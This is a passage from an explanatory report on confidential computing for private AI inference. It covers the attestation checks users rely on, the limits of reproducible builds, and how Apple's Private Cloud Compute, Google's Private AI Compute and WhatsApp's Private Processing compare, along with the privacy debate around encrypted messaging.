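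The two researchers work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. They measured speed but didn't test whether the protection could be broken. They also found that a GPU can't use one of NVLink's shortcuts for sending the same data to several other GPUs at once, and that developers lose some tools for measuring performance because those tools could leak information. Encrypted transfers from the main processor reach about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, so filling one B200's memory takes at least 18 seconds. This mostly affects start-up, because the parameters stay in the GPU afterwards.

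Nvidia's Rubin generation extends protection to a whole rack of machines. Its largest system joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one protected area, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every connection between them. Nvidia says the platform's chips are in full production. Gu and colleagues tested a single H100, so their results don't show whether the newer connections are secure.

Chip makers also want to remove the staging buffer. Under a scheme called trusted I/O, the virtual machine would check a GPU and then let it read private memory directly over an encrypted connection. The main processor, the GPU and the operating system must all support this. Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but release notes for a recent Nvidia driver, cited by Gu and colleagues, showed that H100 and Blackwell GPUs still relied on staging buffers. With direct access, the software would have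 less to encrypt and so fewer chances to leave something unencrypted.

### What the user still has to trust

The table lists the trusted computing base of a typical service that uses confidential GPUs. A serious fault in any item listed could expose prompts or let a dishonest operator pass the user's checks.

| Component | Usual supplier | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor and its security firmware | Intel or AMD | The host can read the virtual machine's memory |
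| GPU and its firmware | Nvidia | The host can read the GPU's protected memory |
| Keys that sign attestations | Intel or AMD, and Nvidia | A thief can make a fake enclave look genuine |
| Virtual machine's firmware and operating system | Open-source projects and the operator | An intruder can take control from inside |
| GPU driver and CUDA | Nvidia | Some data travels to the GPU unencrypted |
| Model server, such as the open-source program vLLM, and its libraries | Open-source projects | A bug sends one user's text to another |
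| Code that decrypts prompts and deletes data | Operator | Prompts remain in memory or appear in a log |
| Tools that build the software | Open-source projects and the operator | A program contains hidden code that its source doesn't show |
| Attestation verifier and the user's app | Chip maker and app developer | The app sends a prompt to the wrong machine |

The table leaves out the host and the gateway, since the design does not rely on either to keep prompts secret.

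Operators can reduce the number of possible faults by removing software that the model doesn't need. OpenPcc's node, for example, has no remote login, command line or tool for installing programs, so an administrator has no ordinary way to access it. Operators can also publish their own code for others to inspect, but they can't publish the chip makers' closed parts. Even a service whose own software is entirely open therefore depends on GPU firmware that outsiders can't fully examine.

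## How to check an attestation, and what a valid one proves

A provider can publish an accurate description of a private service and still run different software on its servers. An attestation protects the user against this only if the app checks it properly. A thorough app makes seven checks, and skipping any one can give an attacker a way in. In tests of *OpenPcc*, the checks took about 1.5 milliseconds on the user's side. Producing an attestation took about two seconds, but many requests can share it.

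### Who takes part in a check

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a vocabulary for this process. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, define three main roles:

- The attester is the machine that has to prove its state. It produces signed evidence, including its measurements.
- The verifier examines the evidence and gives a verdict.
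- The relying party uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the attester, for example with a prompt.

The verifier relies on two other parties. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware, and a reference value provider publishes the fingerprints of approved software.

One company or device can take several roles. In OpenPcc, Intel is the verifier, and the server shows Intel's signed verdict to the user's app. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the enclaves that WhatsApp uses for tasks such as summarising unread messages. In that system, the app on the phone examines the processor's evidence itself.

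| Role | OpenPcc | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Server that runs the model | Meta's server |
| Endorser | Intel and Nvidia | AMD and Nvidia |
| Reference value provider | Service operator, and Nvidia for the GPU | Meta, and Nvidia for the GPU |
| Verifier | Intel's attestation service | The app for the processor, and the enclave for the GPU |
| Relying party | User's app | User's app |

A provider that ran the verifier itself could approve its own altered servers. Verification by Intel avoids this problem, and OpenPcc's users already have to trust Intel because it makes the processor.

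### Check 1: send a fresh random number

The app picks a long random number, known as a nonce, and sends it to the server. The hardware includes the number in the statement it signs. Nobody could have predicted the number, so a statement that contains it must be new.

Without a nonce, an attacker can reuse an old attestation. Suppose an attacker breaks into an enclave once and copies its private key. Even if the provider notices and restarts the machine with a new key, the attacker can set up a server elsewhere, present the old attestation and decrypt whatever people send to it. WhatsApp's system had this gap until auditors found it before launch, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

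A signed timestamp can do the same job, but many enclaves have no clock of their own and would have to rely on the host's. As a compromise, OpenPcc uses a nonce from Intel's verifier, whose verdict stays valid for five minutes, so the server doesn't have to repeat the two-second process for every prompt.

A nonce shows when the hardware signed the statement, but the measurements in it may be much older. A server that started in March can sign a new statement today about the code it measured in March.

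### Check 2: follow the signature to the chip maker

Each processor signs with its own private key. The chip maker issues a certificate for the matching public key, and the app follows the chain of certificates up to the maker's root key, which it has stored in advance. Without this step, anyone could fool the app by copying the right fingerprints into a document and signing it with their own key.

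The app's stored root keys also need protection, because anyone who can add a key to the list can make the app accept any machine. *OpenPcc* argues that the company running a service should not also vouch for the service's hardware. Apple's service does not meet this condition because Apple designs the chips.

A valid signature shows that the chip is genuine, but anyone can buy a genuine chip, so it could be in a guarded data centre or on an attacker's desk. After the WhatsApp audit, Meta added controls on which processors the system would trust. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a second endorsement that shows which organisation holds the machine. The user then has to trust that organisation to keep attackers away from the machine.

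### Check 3: check the firmware version and cancelled keys

Chip makers regularly fix security holes in the firmware that protects enclaves. A processor with old firmware still passes the signature check, but an attacker may know how to extract its secrets. For example, researchers have published attacks that extract keys from older versions of AMD's firmware. The app should set a minimum firmware version and reject anything older.

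The app can't rely on the version number the firmware reports, since compromised firmware can report a false one. AMD's processors derive their signing key from a secret built into the chip and the version numbers of its firmware. A different version therefore produces a different key, and AMD's certificate for each key lists the version. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential testing of AI models, concludes from this that a machine cannot misreport the version it runs. This holds only if the app reads the version from the certificate, which WhatsApp's app did not do until the audit.

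OpenPcc's client accepts processors with out-of-date software, so it gives up much of this protection. But if a client enforces a strict minimum version, the service stops working on any server that the provider has not yet updated.

If someone steals a signing key, the chip maker can revoke (cancel) the key's certificate. An app that doesn't check for revoked certificates will keep accepting attestations forged by the thief. Even an app that does check can accept these forgeries until the chip maker learns of the theft and revokes the certificate.

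### Check 4: compare the measurements

The app now compares the enclave's measurements with the reference values for the software it expects. Without this comparison, the provider could use a genuine, fully patched enclave to run a program that records every prompt.

Several components start one after another in an enclave, and the system can combine their fingerprints into a single value. For each component, it calculates:

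new value = hash(old value, hash of component)

Real hashes can be more than a hundred digits long, but this toy example uses numbers below 997. The combined value starts at 0. For each component, the new value is the remainder when 31 times the old value plus the component's hash is divided by 997. Suppose the hashes are 412 for the firmware, 705 for the settings file and 268 for the model server. Someone then edits the settings file to switch on remote login, which changes its hash to 130.

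| Component | Published version | Remote login switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0 × 31 + 412 = 412, remainder 412 | 0 × 31 + 412 = 412, remainder 412 |
| Settings file | 412 × 31 + 705 = 13,477, remainder 516 | 412 × 31 + 130 = 12,902, remainder 938 |
| Model server | 516 × 31 + 268 = 16,264, remainder 312 | 938 × 31 + 268 = 29,346, remainder 433 |

The firmware and the model server are the same in both columns, but the final value is 433 instead of 312, so the app doesn't send the prompt. The final value also depends on the order of measurement. Measuring the model server before the settings file would give 163.

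Software can add to the value but can't set it to a chosen number, so a program that starts late can't erase the record of an earlier one. In the toy version, an attacker could get back to 312 by supplying a model server whose hash is 147. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a component.

Each component measures the next, but nothing measures the first, so the verifier has to take the chip maker's word for it.

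The app must also compare every value that matters. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) explains that AMD's SEV-SNP reports one measurement, while Intel's TDX has five, four of which software can extend while the enclave runs. OpenPcc's design covers the firmware, operating system and AI software, but the only processor measurement named in the description of its prototype client is the firmware's. A client that checked no other processor measurement could accept an altered operating system.

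Designers decide what to measure. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) leaves a gateway's routing rules and prices out of the measurement so that the operator can change them without changing the fingerprint. The rules and prices arrive later as signed messages. An unmeasured input is dangerous if it can change what the program does. The WhatsApp auditors found one that would have let an insider load other code without affecting the attestation.

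The attestation also records whether the enclave is in debug mode, which developers use to look inside a running program. An app that ignores this setting could send a prompt to an enclave that runs the right code but lets the server's operator read the prompt.

### Check 5: check the GPU's evidence

If nobody checks the GPU's own signed report, the prompt could pass from a well-protected virtual machine to a GPU with altered firmware or with its confidential mode switched off.

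OpenPcc's client uses Intel's verdict to check that the GPU is the expected model, its measurements match, and its debugging interface is off.

In WhatsApp's system, the confidential virtual machine, rather than the phone app, compares the GPU's report with Nvidia's reference values and shuts down if they differ. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the model server starts only after the GPU has passed its check. This is reasonable because the user's app checks the measurement of the software that includes the GPU-checking code, although the app can't catch a mistake in that code.

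### Check 6: confirm that the key belongs to the enclave

The app compares the public key it received with the hash in the attestation, so that an attacker can't substitute a different key.

A normal TLS certificate can't replace this check. It shows that a connection leads to the company's web address, but *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid certificate and a valid attestation may belong to different machines. The certificate could belong to a gateway that reads every prompt, while the attestation comes from an enclave behind it.

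If an attestation isn't securely tied to the user's connection, an attacker can relay it. The attacker connects to a genuine enclave and passes its attestation to the user over a separate connection. *TEE Anchor* explains that this attack can work if the attestation includes only a nonce. If it includes the server's certificate, the attacker also needs a private key from inside the enclave or from the hardware that signs attestations. This is a practical problem. An IETF draft reports that an analysis of several systems in use led to a security notice rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

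Some designs send the attestation in place of the normal certificate. The user then knows that a genuine enclave is at the other end, but not whose it is. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) showed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an attacker can divert such a connection to a different server, possibly one the attacker can physically tamper with.

The safest approach is to check the company's identity and the enclave, and to tie both checks to the same connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* does this by attesting the new key that a server creates for each connection and holding back outgoing data until the check succeeds. Engineers have not settled on one method, and a September 2026 IETF draft compares several candidates for a standard.

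The key that encrypts the answer needs the same care. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a service whose gateway could have replaced that key with its own and read the answers.

### Check 7: look the software up in a public log

The provider usually publishes the reference values for its own software, so it could give one person's app a different value that matches an altered program. All the earlier checks would still pass.

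A transparency log, a public record that the provider can add to but not delete from, makes this hard to hide. The app accepts a measurement only if it appears in the log, so a provider that wanted to spy on one user would first have to publish the altered program's fingerprint. The WhatsApp app checks a log run by Cloudflare, a separate internet company. Apple also uses its log to publish the software itself.

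A log lists software whether or not it is safe. The fingerprint of a malicious program can go unnoticed there until somebody investigates it, so the log deters cheating only if people monitor it. A dishonest log operator could also show one user a different list, so it helps to have an outside company run the log and to compare copies. After an incident, auditors can use saved logs and attestations to work out what was running on a given day.

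### From a fingerprint to a statement about behaviour

The app has now verified that the enclave started with software whose fingerprint is 312 in the toy example. Nobody can tell from that number whether the software stores prompts, so someone has to read the source code, the human-readable version of the program, and judge what it does. They then build the program from that code and calculate its fingerprint. If it matches the one in the attestation, the enclave started with software built from the code they read.

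This works only if two people who build the same code get exactly the same program. Ordinary build tools often insert the date or a folder name, which doesn't affect what the program does but completely changes its fingerprint. A reproducible build removes such differences.

Published source code proves little by itself. *Dstack* (2025), a paper on software for running programs in enclaves, notes that attestation can't show whether a program matches its supposed source. The developer could run something else, an intruder could add malicious code during the build, or the build tools could add it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly note that if one party controls the build, the others lose their assurance, even if nobody has broken in.

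Wilde and colleagues examined 115 enclave projects and reproduced the fingerprints of only 10, seven from public instructions alone and three with help from the developers. One of the 10 was the enclave that the messaging app Signal uses to find out which of a person's contacts have accounts. The team could not try to reproduce another 88 because they lacked either source code or a reference value. Most of the 115 projects used Intel's older SGX technology and more than a quarter were academic, so the result is a poor guide to how many private chatbots are reproducible.

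The obstacles to reproducing a build were often small. The team reproduced Microsoft's CCF framework after its developers supplied the name of the folder used for the original build. A version of the MongoDB database can't be reproduced because each build creates a new certificate and includes it in the measured code. Tools that lock the exact version of every component used in a build seem to help. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used them were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 whose build system the team could not identify.

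The researchers reproduced four of the 15 projects that used AMD's SEV-SNP and none of the three that used TDX. In one of the TDX projects, two of the five measurements matched, and the developers did not reply when asked why the other three did not. Another developer told the researchers that reproducibility was "virtually impossible to guarantee" for confidential virtual machines because they contain so much software, but the four SEV-SNP successes suggest that this is too pessimistic.

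Only one of the 12 developers interviewed treated reproducibility as a priority. At another interviewee's company, an employee assigned to the problem solved it in five or six weeks. A company selling privacy can afford that, so most providers without reproducible builds have probably not tried very hard.

### When nobody can rebuild the program

*Kettle* (2026) describes an alternative in which the build runs inside an enclave. The hardware signs a statement that this source code produced this program, so nobody has to repeat the build to check. Users have to trust the hardware for both the build and the service, so a single flaw in the chip could undermine both.

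No outsider can rebuild the lowest layers of the processor's software, because Intel and AMD keep them closed. *Double Blind Evals* argues that this is tolerable because every customer gets the same version, so an operator can't alter it to target one person. This doesn't protect customers from a flaw in the chip maker's version.

Companies may also want to keep their own code or model secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running an auditing program in an enclave to examine the secret material and sign the result. For a model, the result could be a security test score and the fingerprint of the model's parameters. The service's attestation later includes the same fingerprint, so the user knows that the audited model is running. The user learns only about the properties that someone chose to test.

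### Why someone has to read the code

A matching fingerprint means little if nobody has read the code, because the fingerprint would match even if the published code sent every prompt to the provider.

Miller, who has audited private AI services as a volunteer, found that the software behind three of these services, NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, had received only one professional audit. That audit, in 2025, covered dstack, a component they share. Miller also knew of no private inference provider covered by a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

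Volunteers do most of the checking and have found real problems. But four volunteer reviews of the code behind Venice's encryption, including Miller's, missed a flaw that another researcher later reported. Public code lets people look for such flaws, but a user still needs to know who has reviewed it and how closely.

### Who checks for an ordinary user

Few people will rebuild a program or follow a chain of certificates by hand. Their app can run the seven checks automatically, but it depends on outside auditors to evaluate source code. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a small group of skilled users could verify fingerprints and publish them for everyone else to use.

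*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025), which also discusses ordinary software, found very few independent groups that rebuild programs and compare the results. It identified no app store that used such results to warn customers.

The user's own device should run the checks. If a gateway runs them and reports success, the user must trust the gateway. Similarly, if the provider's website shows a "verified" badge but the app hasn't checked anything, the user must trust the provider.

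**If the provider also supplies the app**, the user has to trust the provider again. The app could skip the checks, accept any fingerprint or send a second copy of the prompt somewhere else, and the user would see no difference on the screen. WhatsApp users are in this position because Meta makes the app and runs the servers.

The checks are still worth having in such an app. An intruder who breaks into the servers usually can't change the software on people's phones, so an honest app would refuse to send prompts to an altered server. Researchers can also inspect the app, which they can't do with a server in a data centre, so a company that put a dishonest app on millions of phones would run a high risk of getting caught.

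A website offers weaker protection. The browser normally checks only the TLS certificate, so any attestation check has to come from code in the page, which the provider sends again on each visit. The provider, or an intruder on its web server, could send altered code to one person on a single visit, and nobody else would have a copy to examine.

An app from an independent developer avoids much of this problem. A company called teemoon, for example, makes an Android app for NEAR AI and publishes reviews of NEAR AI's software. The user has to trust teemoon's app, but NEAR AI can't switch off the app's checks.

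### What a valid attestation shows

If the app makes all seven checks properly, and the hardware and its signing keys are sound, a valid attestation supports these claims:

- The evidence comes from genuine chips with firmware no older than the app's minimum version.
- The enclave started with the measured code and settings that match the published fingerprint, and debug mode was off.
- The private key that can decrypt the prompt belongs to that enclave.

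It does not show any of the following:

- The code is free of bugs. An intruder who exploits a flaw after the enclave has started may leave its measurements unchanged, so the attestation still passes.
- The machine is physically safe. Someone with access to the hardware may be able to extract its keys and forge attestations.
- The service handles data well afterwards. The approved code may store conversations or send part of a prompt to a search engine.
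- The answer is good. A model can give bad medical advice in complete privacy, and unless the measurements cover the model's parameters, the user can't even be sure which model wrote it.

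## Private cloud processing built into phones and messaging apps

Most people who use an enclave do so without choosing to. When they ask a phone to rewrite an email or an app to summarise a group chat, the software sends the text to a data centre if the job is too big for the device. Apple, Google and Meta have each built a private system for these requests. Each company promises privacy and also writes the software that checks the server.

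### Apple's five requirements

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones, tablets and computers. Originally, all the servers, called nodes, used Apple-designed chips and a cut-down version of the iPhone's operating system. The whole server is the protected area, rather than an enclave within a host, and Apple tries to lock its own staff out of it. *Private Cloud Compute*, an account of the design by Apple's engineers, lists five requirements.

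**Stateless computation** means that a node uses a person's data only to answer the request and deletes it after returning the answer. Software can leave stray copies behind, so Apple's nodes regularly recycle the areas of memory that handle requests. They also encrypt their storage with a random key, which a small security processor called the Secure Enclave replaces at every restart and never saves. If a program writes part of a prompt to the disk by mistake, nobody can read it after the next restart.

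**Enforceable guarantees** are promises that technology enforces, without relying on staff to follow rules. Apple gives the example of a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests across servers. In an ordinary service, it may decrypt the traffic, and an engineer looking for a fault could end up recording thousands of prompts. PCC's load balancer has no keys to decrypt requests. Each node can run only the programs on a list that Apple has signed. The Secure Enclave loads this list, and the node can't add to it until it restarts. The Secure Enclave also protects the keys that decrypt requests, so that nobody can copy them.

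**No privileged runtime access** means that even an engineer dealing with an emergency cannot bypass the protections. The nodes have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose log, and can send out only records whose contents Apple specified and reviewed in advance.

**Non-targetability** means that attackers who break into a node, perhaps by tampering with the hardware, should not be able to choose whose requests they get. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Its teams inspect the server again in the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process, before the node receives a certificate. Phones refuse to send data to a node without one.

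Apple also makes it hard to steer a particular person's requests to a particular node. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, and the part of the request that the load balancer can read doesn't identify the user. The load balancer offers the phone a small set of nodes, and the phone encrypts the request only for those. Suppose there are 10,000 nodes and each phone receives a set of 20. An attacker who controls one node could decrypt about one request in 500, but couldn't choose which ones. If the attacker also took over the load balancer and made it offer the compromised node more often, auditors could detect statistically that the node appeared in too many sets.

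**Verifiable transparency** means that researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the nodes run it. Phones send data only to nodes whose measurements appear in Apple's transparency log. Apple also publishes the software, but may take up to 90 days after the log entry, so a phone can send data to a version that outsiders have not yet been able to examine. Most of what Apple publishes is compiled software, which is harder to study than source code.

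### A ticket that Apple can't trace

The relay hides where a request came from, but Apple still has to reject requests from people who aren't entitled to use the service. An ordinary login would reveal who was asking, so PCC uses blind signatures, which let Apple sign a ticket without seeing its number.

In a toy version, all results are remainders after division by 33. The phone picks ticket number 9 and a secret number, 2. It multiplies 9 by 2³ to get 72, which leaves a remainder of 6, and sends the 6 to Apple. Apple can check who is asking before it signs. It signs by raising 6 to the power of 7, its own secret number, which leaves a remainder of 30. The phone divides 30 by 2 to get 15, the signature for ticket 9.

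Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, because 15³ is 3,375, which leaves 9 when divided by 33. When the phone later presents ticket 9 with the signature 15, Apple can tell that the ticket is genuine. But it has seen only the numbers 6 and 30 before, so it can't tell whose ticket this is. With numbers this small, Apple could trace the ticket to a user by trying a few possibilities for each one. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, and any ticket could have produced any of the numbers Apple signed. Each ticket works only once. Google and WhatsApp also use anonymous credentials to check that a request is authorized without identifying the person making it.

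### Apple's move into Google's data centres

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that some PCC requests would run on Google Cloud. Apple had built its newest models with technology behind Google's Gemini models. The most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and using software tools on a person's behalf, now runs on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes systems architect Jonathan Sandhu calling the design an "engineering solution to a business dependency problem". Apple still runs its own servers alongside Google's.

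The new nodes use confidential virtual machines based on Intel's TDX, with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. They also use Google's Titan security chip, which helps check that the machine started with the right firmware (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

Apple still decides which software may run, and its devices trust only what it has approved. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so a genuine Intel server in an attacker's possession would not be listed. The keys that phones use to encrypt requests belong to a separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input, so an intruder who exploited a bug in the model server would not automatically get them.

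Most enclave services leave the host's software out of the trusted computing base. Apple includes it, because someone who controls the host might spy on an enclave through side channels. The host's software must therefore meet the same rules on transparency and staff access as the software inside the enclave. Apple and Google developed an open-source system for the host so that outsiders can inspect it.

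Users must now trust Intel, Nvidia and Google as well as Apple. For components that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent suppliers must attest to the software. One dishonest or hacked supplier should therefore not be able to pass off altered software as approved. This would not help if a flaw in Intel's processor let someone read the memory of a machine running the approved software. Google also has physical control of the machines. On the other hand, attestation no longer depends entirely on chips made by Apple, as it does in Apple's own data centres.

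Sandhu also asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it could not make of Apple. Google doesn't have the keys to decrypt the requests, so an order to hand over data should yield only encrypted text. An order to help tamper with the machines would be harder to defend against, and InfoQ describes the question as unresolved.

Apple announced the system before all of its protections were in place. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* reports that Apple planned to add them gradually during the summer's beta test, so early testers had less protection than the full design provides.

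### What Apple has shipped and opened to researchers

In September 2026 Apple introduced a use of PCC that has little to do with chatbots, an optional camera mode that produces a "reference image" (Apple, 2026). This is a photograph with proof that a real iPhone sensor captured it during a certain period. The phone uploads the raw sensor data, and PCC turns it into a picture. According to a passage quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), experts can examine the software to confirm that it doesn't alter the image. The published software therefore has to give viewers reason to trust the photograph, as well as protect the person who took it.

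Researchers can study the version for Apple's chips in a Virtual Research Environment, which runs PCC software on a Mac. They can check the log, start a simulated node and send it test prompts. SecurityWeek reports that Apple also released the source code of several components, including the ones that validate nodes' attestations and filter their logs. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple offers rewards to researchers who report flaws.

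Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, used this access to find a flaw in the program that sets up a node when it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an attacker who supplied the node's settings could write files with full administrator rights and send operating data from the node to an outside server. Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000. Selmanaj demonstrated the attack in the research environment, so it isn't evidence that anyone lost data. But the flaw was in software that Apple had approved, so attestation would not have revealed it.

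Apple promised to publish all the software for the nodes at Google, supply research tools and give researchers access to live nodes in a special mode. It planned to release an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in 2026. Live access would be especially useful because researchers can learn little from a simulation on a Mac about how Intel's, Nvidia's and Google's chips work together.

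### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google names two features on Pixel phones that use it. Magic Cue offers suggestions based on information on the phone, and the Recorder app can now summarise transcripts in more languages.

The system's ordinary processors use AMD's enclaves, but the language models run on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs, rather than on confidential GPUs. Google says its hardened TPU platform has "privacy and security properties comparable to a typical TEE". Google is assessing its own chips in its own data centres, so users depend on it more than they would if another company made the hardware.

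Relays run by other companies hide the user's network address. Anonymous tokens show that a request is legitimate without revealing the user's identity to the part of the system that runs the model. TPU machines have no command line that an administrator could use to inspect them.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system before launch. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a review of the overall architecture, then a closer review of selected components. According to InfoQ (2025), these included the code that sets up encrypted sessions and the relay that hides network addresses, and NCC found that the design met privacy and security guidelines.

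The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the reviewers also found a side channel, in which the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal who had sent a request under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because many people use the system at once, which makes it hard to match traffic to one person. This is reasonable for a busy service, but the protection would be weaker when few people were using it.

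*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) is good evidence that outside experts found no fundamental fault in the design. It is weaker evidence about the service today, because the review was completed in November 2025 and Google can change its software at any time. Google's *Private AI Compute technical brief* refers readers to public source code for the encrypted sessions and the anonymous tokens. It also refers to Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal system that lets only approved programs run in Google's data centres. This system makes it harder for a single employee to run altered software, but outsiders can't look up versions in it as they can in a transparency log.

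### WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp had a more difficult starting point because it encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt them. Meta has long told users that it can't read their chats, but an AI feature on its servers needs the text. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) described a solution, which Meta has since expanded.

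The system's first features were writing suggestions and summaries of unread messages. In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a text-only conversation with its assistant, Meta AI. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) also describes Side Chat, a planned feature that would let a person privately ask Meta AI about an ongoing conversation.

Before sending a request, the phone obtains an anonymous credential showing that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp. It then sets up an encrypted connection to Meta's gateway through another company's relay, using a public key it gets from Fastly, a separate internet company. If Meta handed out the keys, it could give one person a unique key and use it to recognise that person's requests. A load balancer picks an enclave without knowing who the user is. The phone checks the enclave's attestation and its entry in Cloudflare's log before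 sending any messages.

Several models may work on one request, and some of them classify text. Even if the text is encrypted, the amount of data going to and from a classifier could hint at the result. Meta therefore designed the system to hide the size of this traffic from its own staff.

Meta acknowledges in its white paper that the system's AMD processors and Nvidia H100 GPUs have security limits. AMD doesn't promise protection against some side channels, and the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the NVLink connections to other GPUs. Meta argues that these connections are hard to tap because they are very fast and nobody sells equipment for doing it. Those obstacles should stop most intruders, but they would hinder Meta less, since it owns the machines and could afford to build the equipment. Meta is considering newer hardware that encrypts NVLink.

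Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch, and Meta fixed the flaws the auditors found. A later problem concerns the connection between phone and enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists the system among those affected by the diversion attacks that Sardar and colleagues studied.

Outsiders can consult Cloudflare's log, which covers the programs and the models' parameters, and users can see transparency reports in the app. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* is a favourable analysis, but it calls the system's verifiable transparency "still partial".

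### How the three compare

Apple gives outsiders the most material to examine. WhatsApp has the advantage that another company runs its log, while Google relies more on its internal controls and on NCC Group's review. The independent audit that Apple commissioned covers only Apple's controls over the system that prepares PCC nodes for service.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing |
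|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's chips, or Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Titan chips at Google | AMD processors and Google's TPUs | AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs |
| Published code | Compiled software for Apple's own nodes and some source code; the same access promised for nodes at Google | Source code for some components | Fingerprints of programs and models; transparency still partial |
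| Log | Public, run by Apple | Internal approval system | Public, run by Cloudflare |
| Audit | Controls over preparing nodes | Architecture and selected components, before launch | System audit, before launch |
| User control | The device decides when to use the cloud, but users can switch off Apple Intelligence | Varies by feature; Magic Cue makes suggestions unprompted | AI features are optional, and a chat setting can keep messages out of them |

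### Do enclaves belong in encrypted messaging?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued in September 2026 that enclaves do not resolve the conflict between AI features and encrypted messaging (Portnoy and Klosowski 2026, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*). Portnoy and Klosowski note that people expect only the participants to be able to read a conversation on apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. Encryption mathematically guarantees that the company running the app can't read messages in transit, but it doesn't protect them after they arrive, when an AI feature on the recipient's phone may process them. Portnoy and Klosowski worry mainly about features that send the text to a company's server, even one that uses an enclave, and less about processing that happens entirely on the phone.

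The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, has also warned in an essay that AI threatens the confidentiality of secure messaging. A summary of that essay, *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, argues that confidential computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and recommends running any AI on the user's own device. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* adds that people tend to treat an assistant as their own, although it belongs to a company that controls access to the data.

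The companies reply that end-to-end encryption can't do this job. Apple's engineers point out that it keeps data private partly by preventing the server from computing on it, and a large model needs the readable text. Meta says it built Private Processing for tasks where end-to-end encryption is impossible and a phone isn't powerful enough. Meta aims for the same level of privacy but acknowledges that the technology is different and requires different security guarantees. NVIDIA says of its own technology that "not even the system's builders" can look at users' conversations, which is too strong a claim given the hardware limits that Meta describes.

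The two sides compare enclaves with different alternatives. Using an enclave is much more private than pasting a group chat into an ordinary chatbot, because fewer people can read the text. But it is less private than reading the messages directly, because the privacy of a conversation that was on the participants' phones now also depends on AMD, Nvidia and the software in Meta's data centre.

WhatsApp users already have to trust Meta's app with their messages, which weakens the objection that Private Processing requires trusting Meta. But the feature also adds ways for messages to leak by accident, such as through a bug in the enclave's software. The EFF is therefore right that an enclave doesn't protect messages as well as end-to-end encryption, though it is still a large improvement on ordinary cloud AI, as the companies say.

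Consent is a harder problem for the companies because better hardware can't solve it. A person who asks for a summary of a group chat also sends other people's messages to the server. Meta sends messages to Private Processing only after a user acts, but only one member of the chat has to act. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting can prevent this in chats where someone has switched it on. The EFF wants companies to give users an accessible way to disable AI features, and to keep operating-system AI out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in.

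Signal adopted a stricter default in November 2026, when it updated its iPhone and Android apps to block AI agents from private chats unless the user changes the setting (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). The block is aimed at assistants such as Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini, which can now read the screen to answer questions or carry out tasks (Cluley, 2026, *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages*). Encryption alone can't keep these assistants out because they read messages after Signal has decrypted them. Signal's block also can't stop a member of the chat from copying a message into a chatbot by hand.

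## Chat services and APIs that run on attested hardware

Apple, Google and Meta tie their private systems to their own devices and apps, so someone who wants to choose the model or use one in their own software needs another service. Six are open to individuals: Confer, Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Phala, Venice and Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser. Some offer a chat app, while others mainly sell an API, which lets a developer's software send prompts to a model. All six use enclaves for at least some models, but they differ in where the prompt becomes readable and whose software checks the attestation.

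### Confer and Tinfoil

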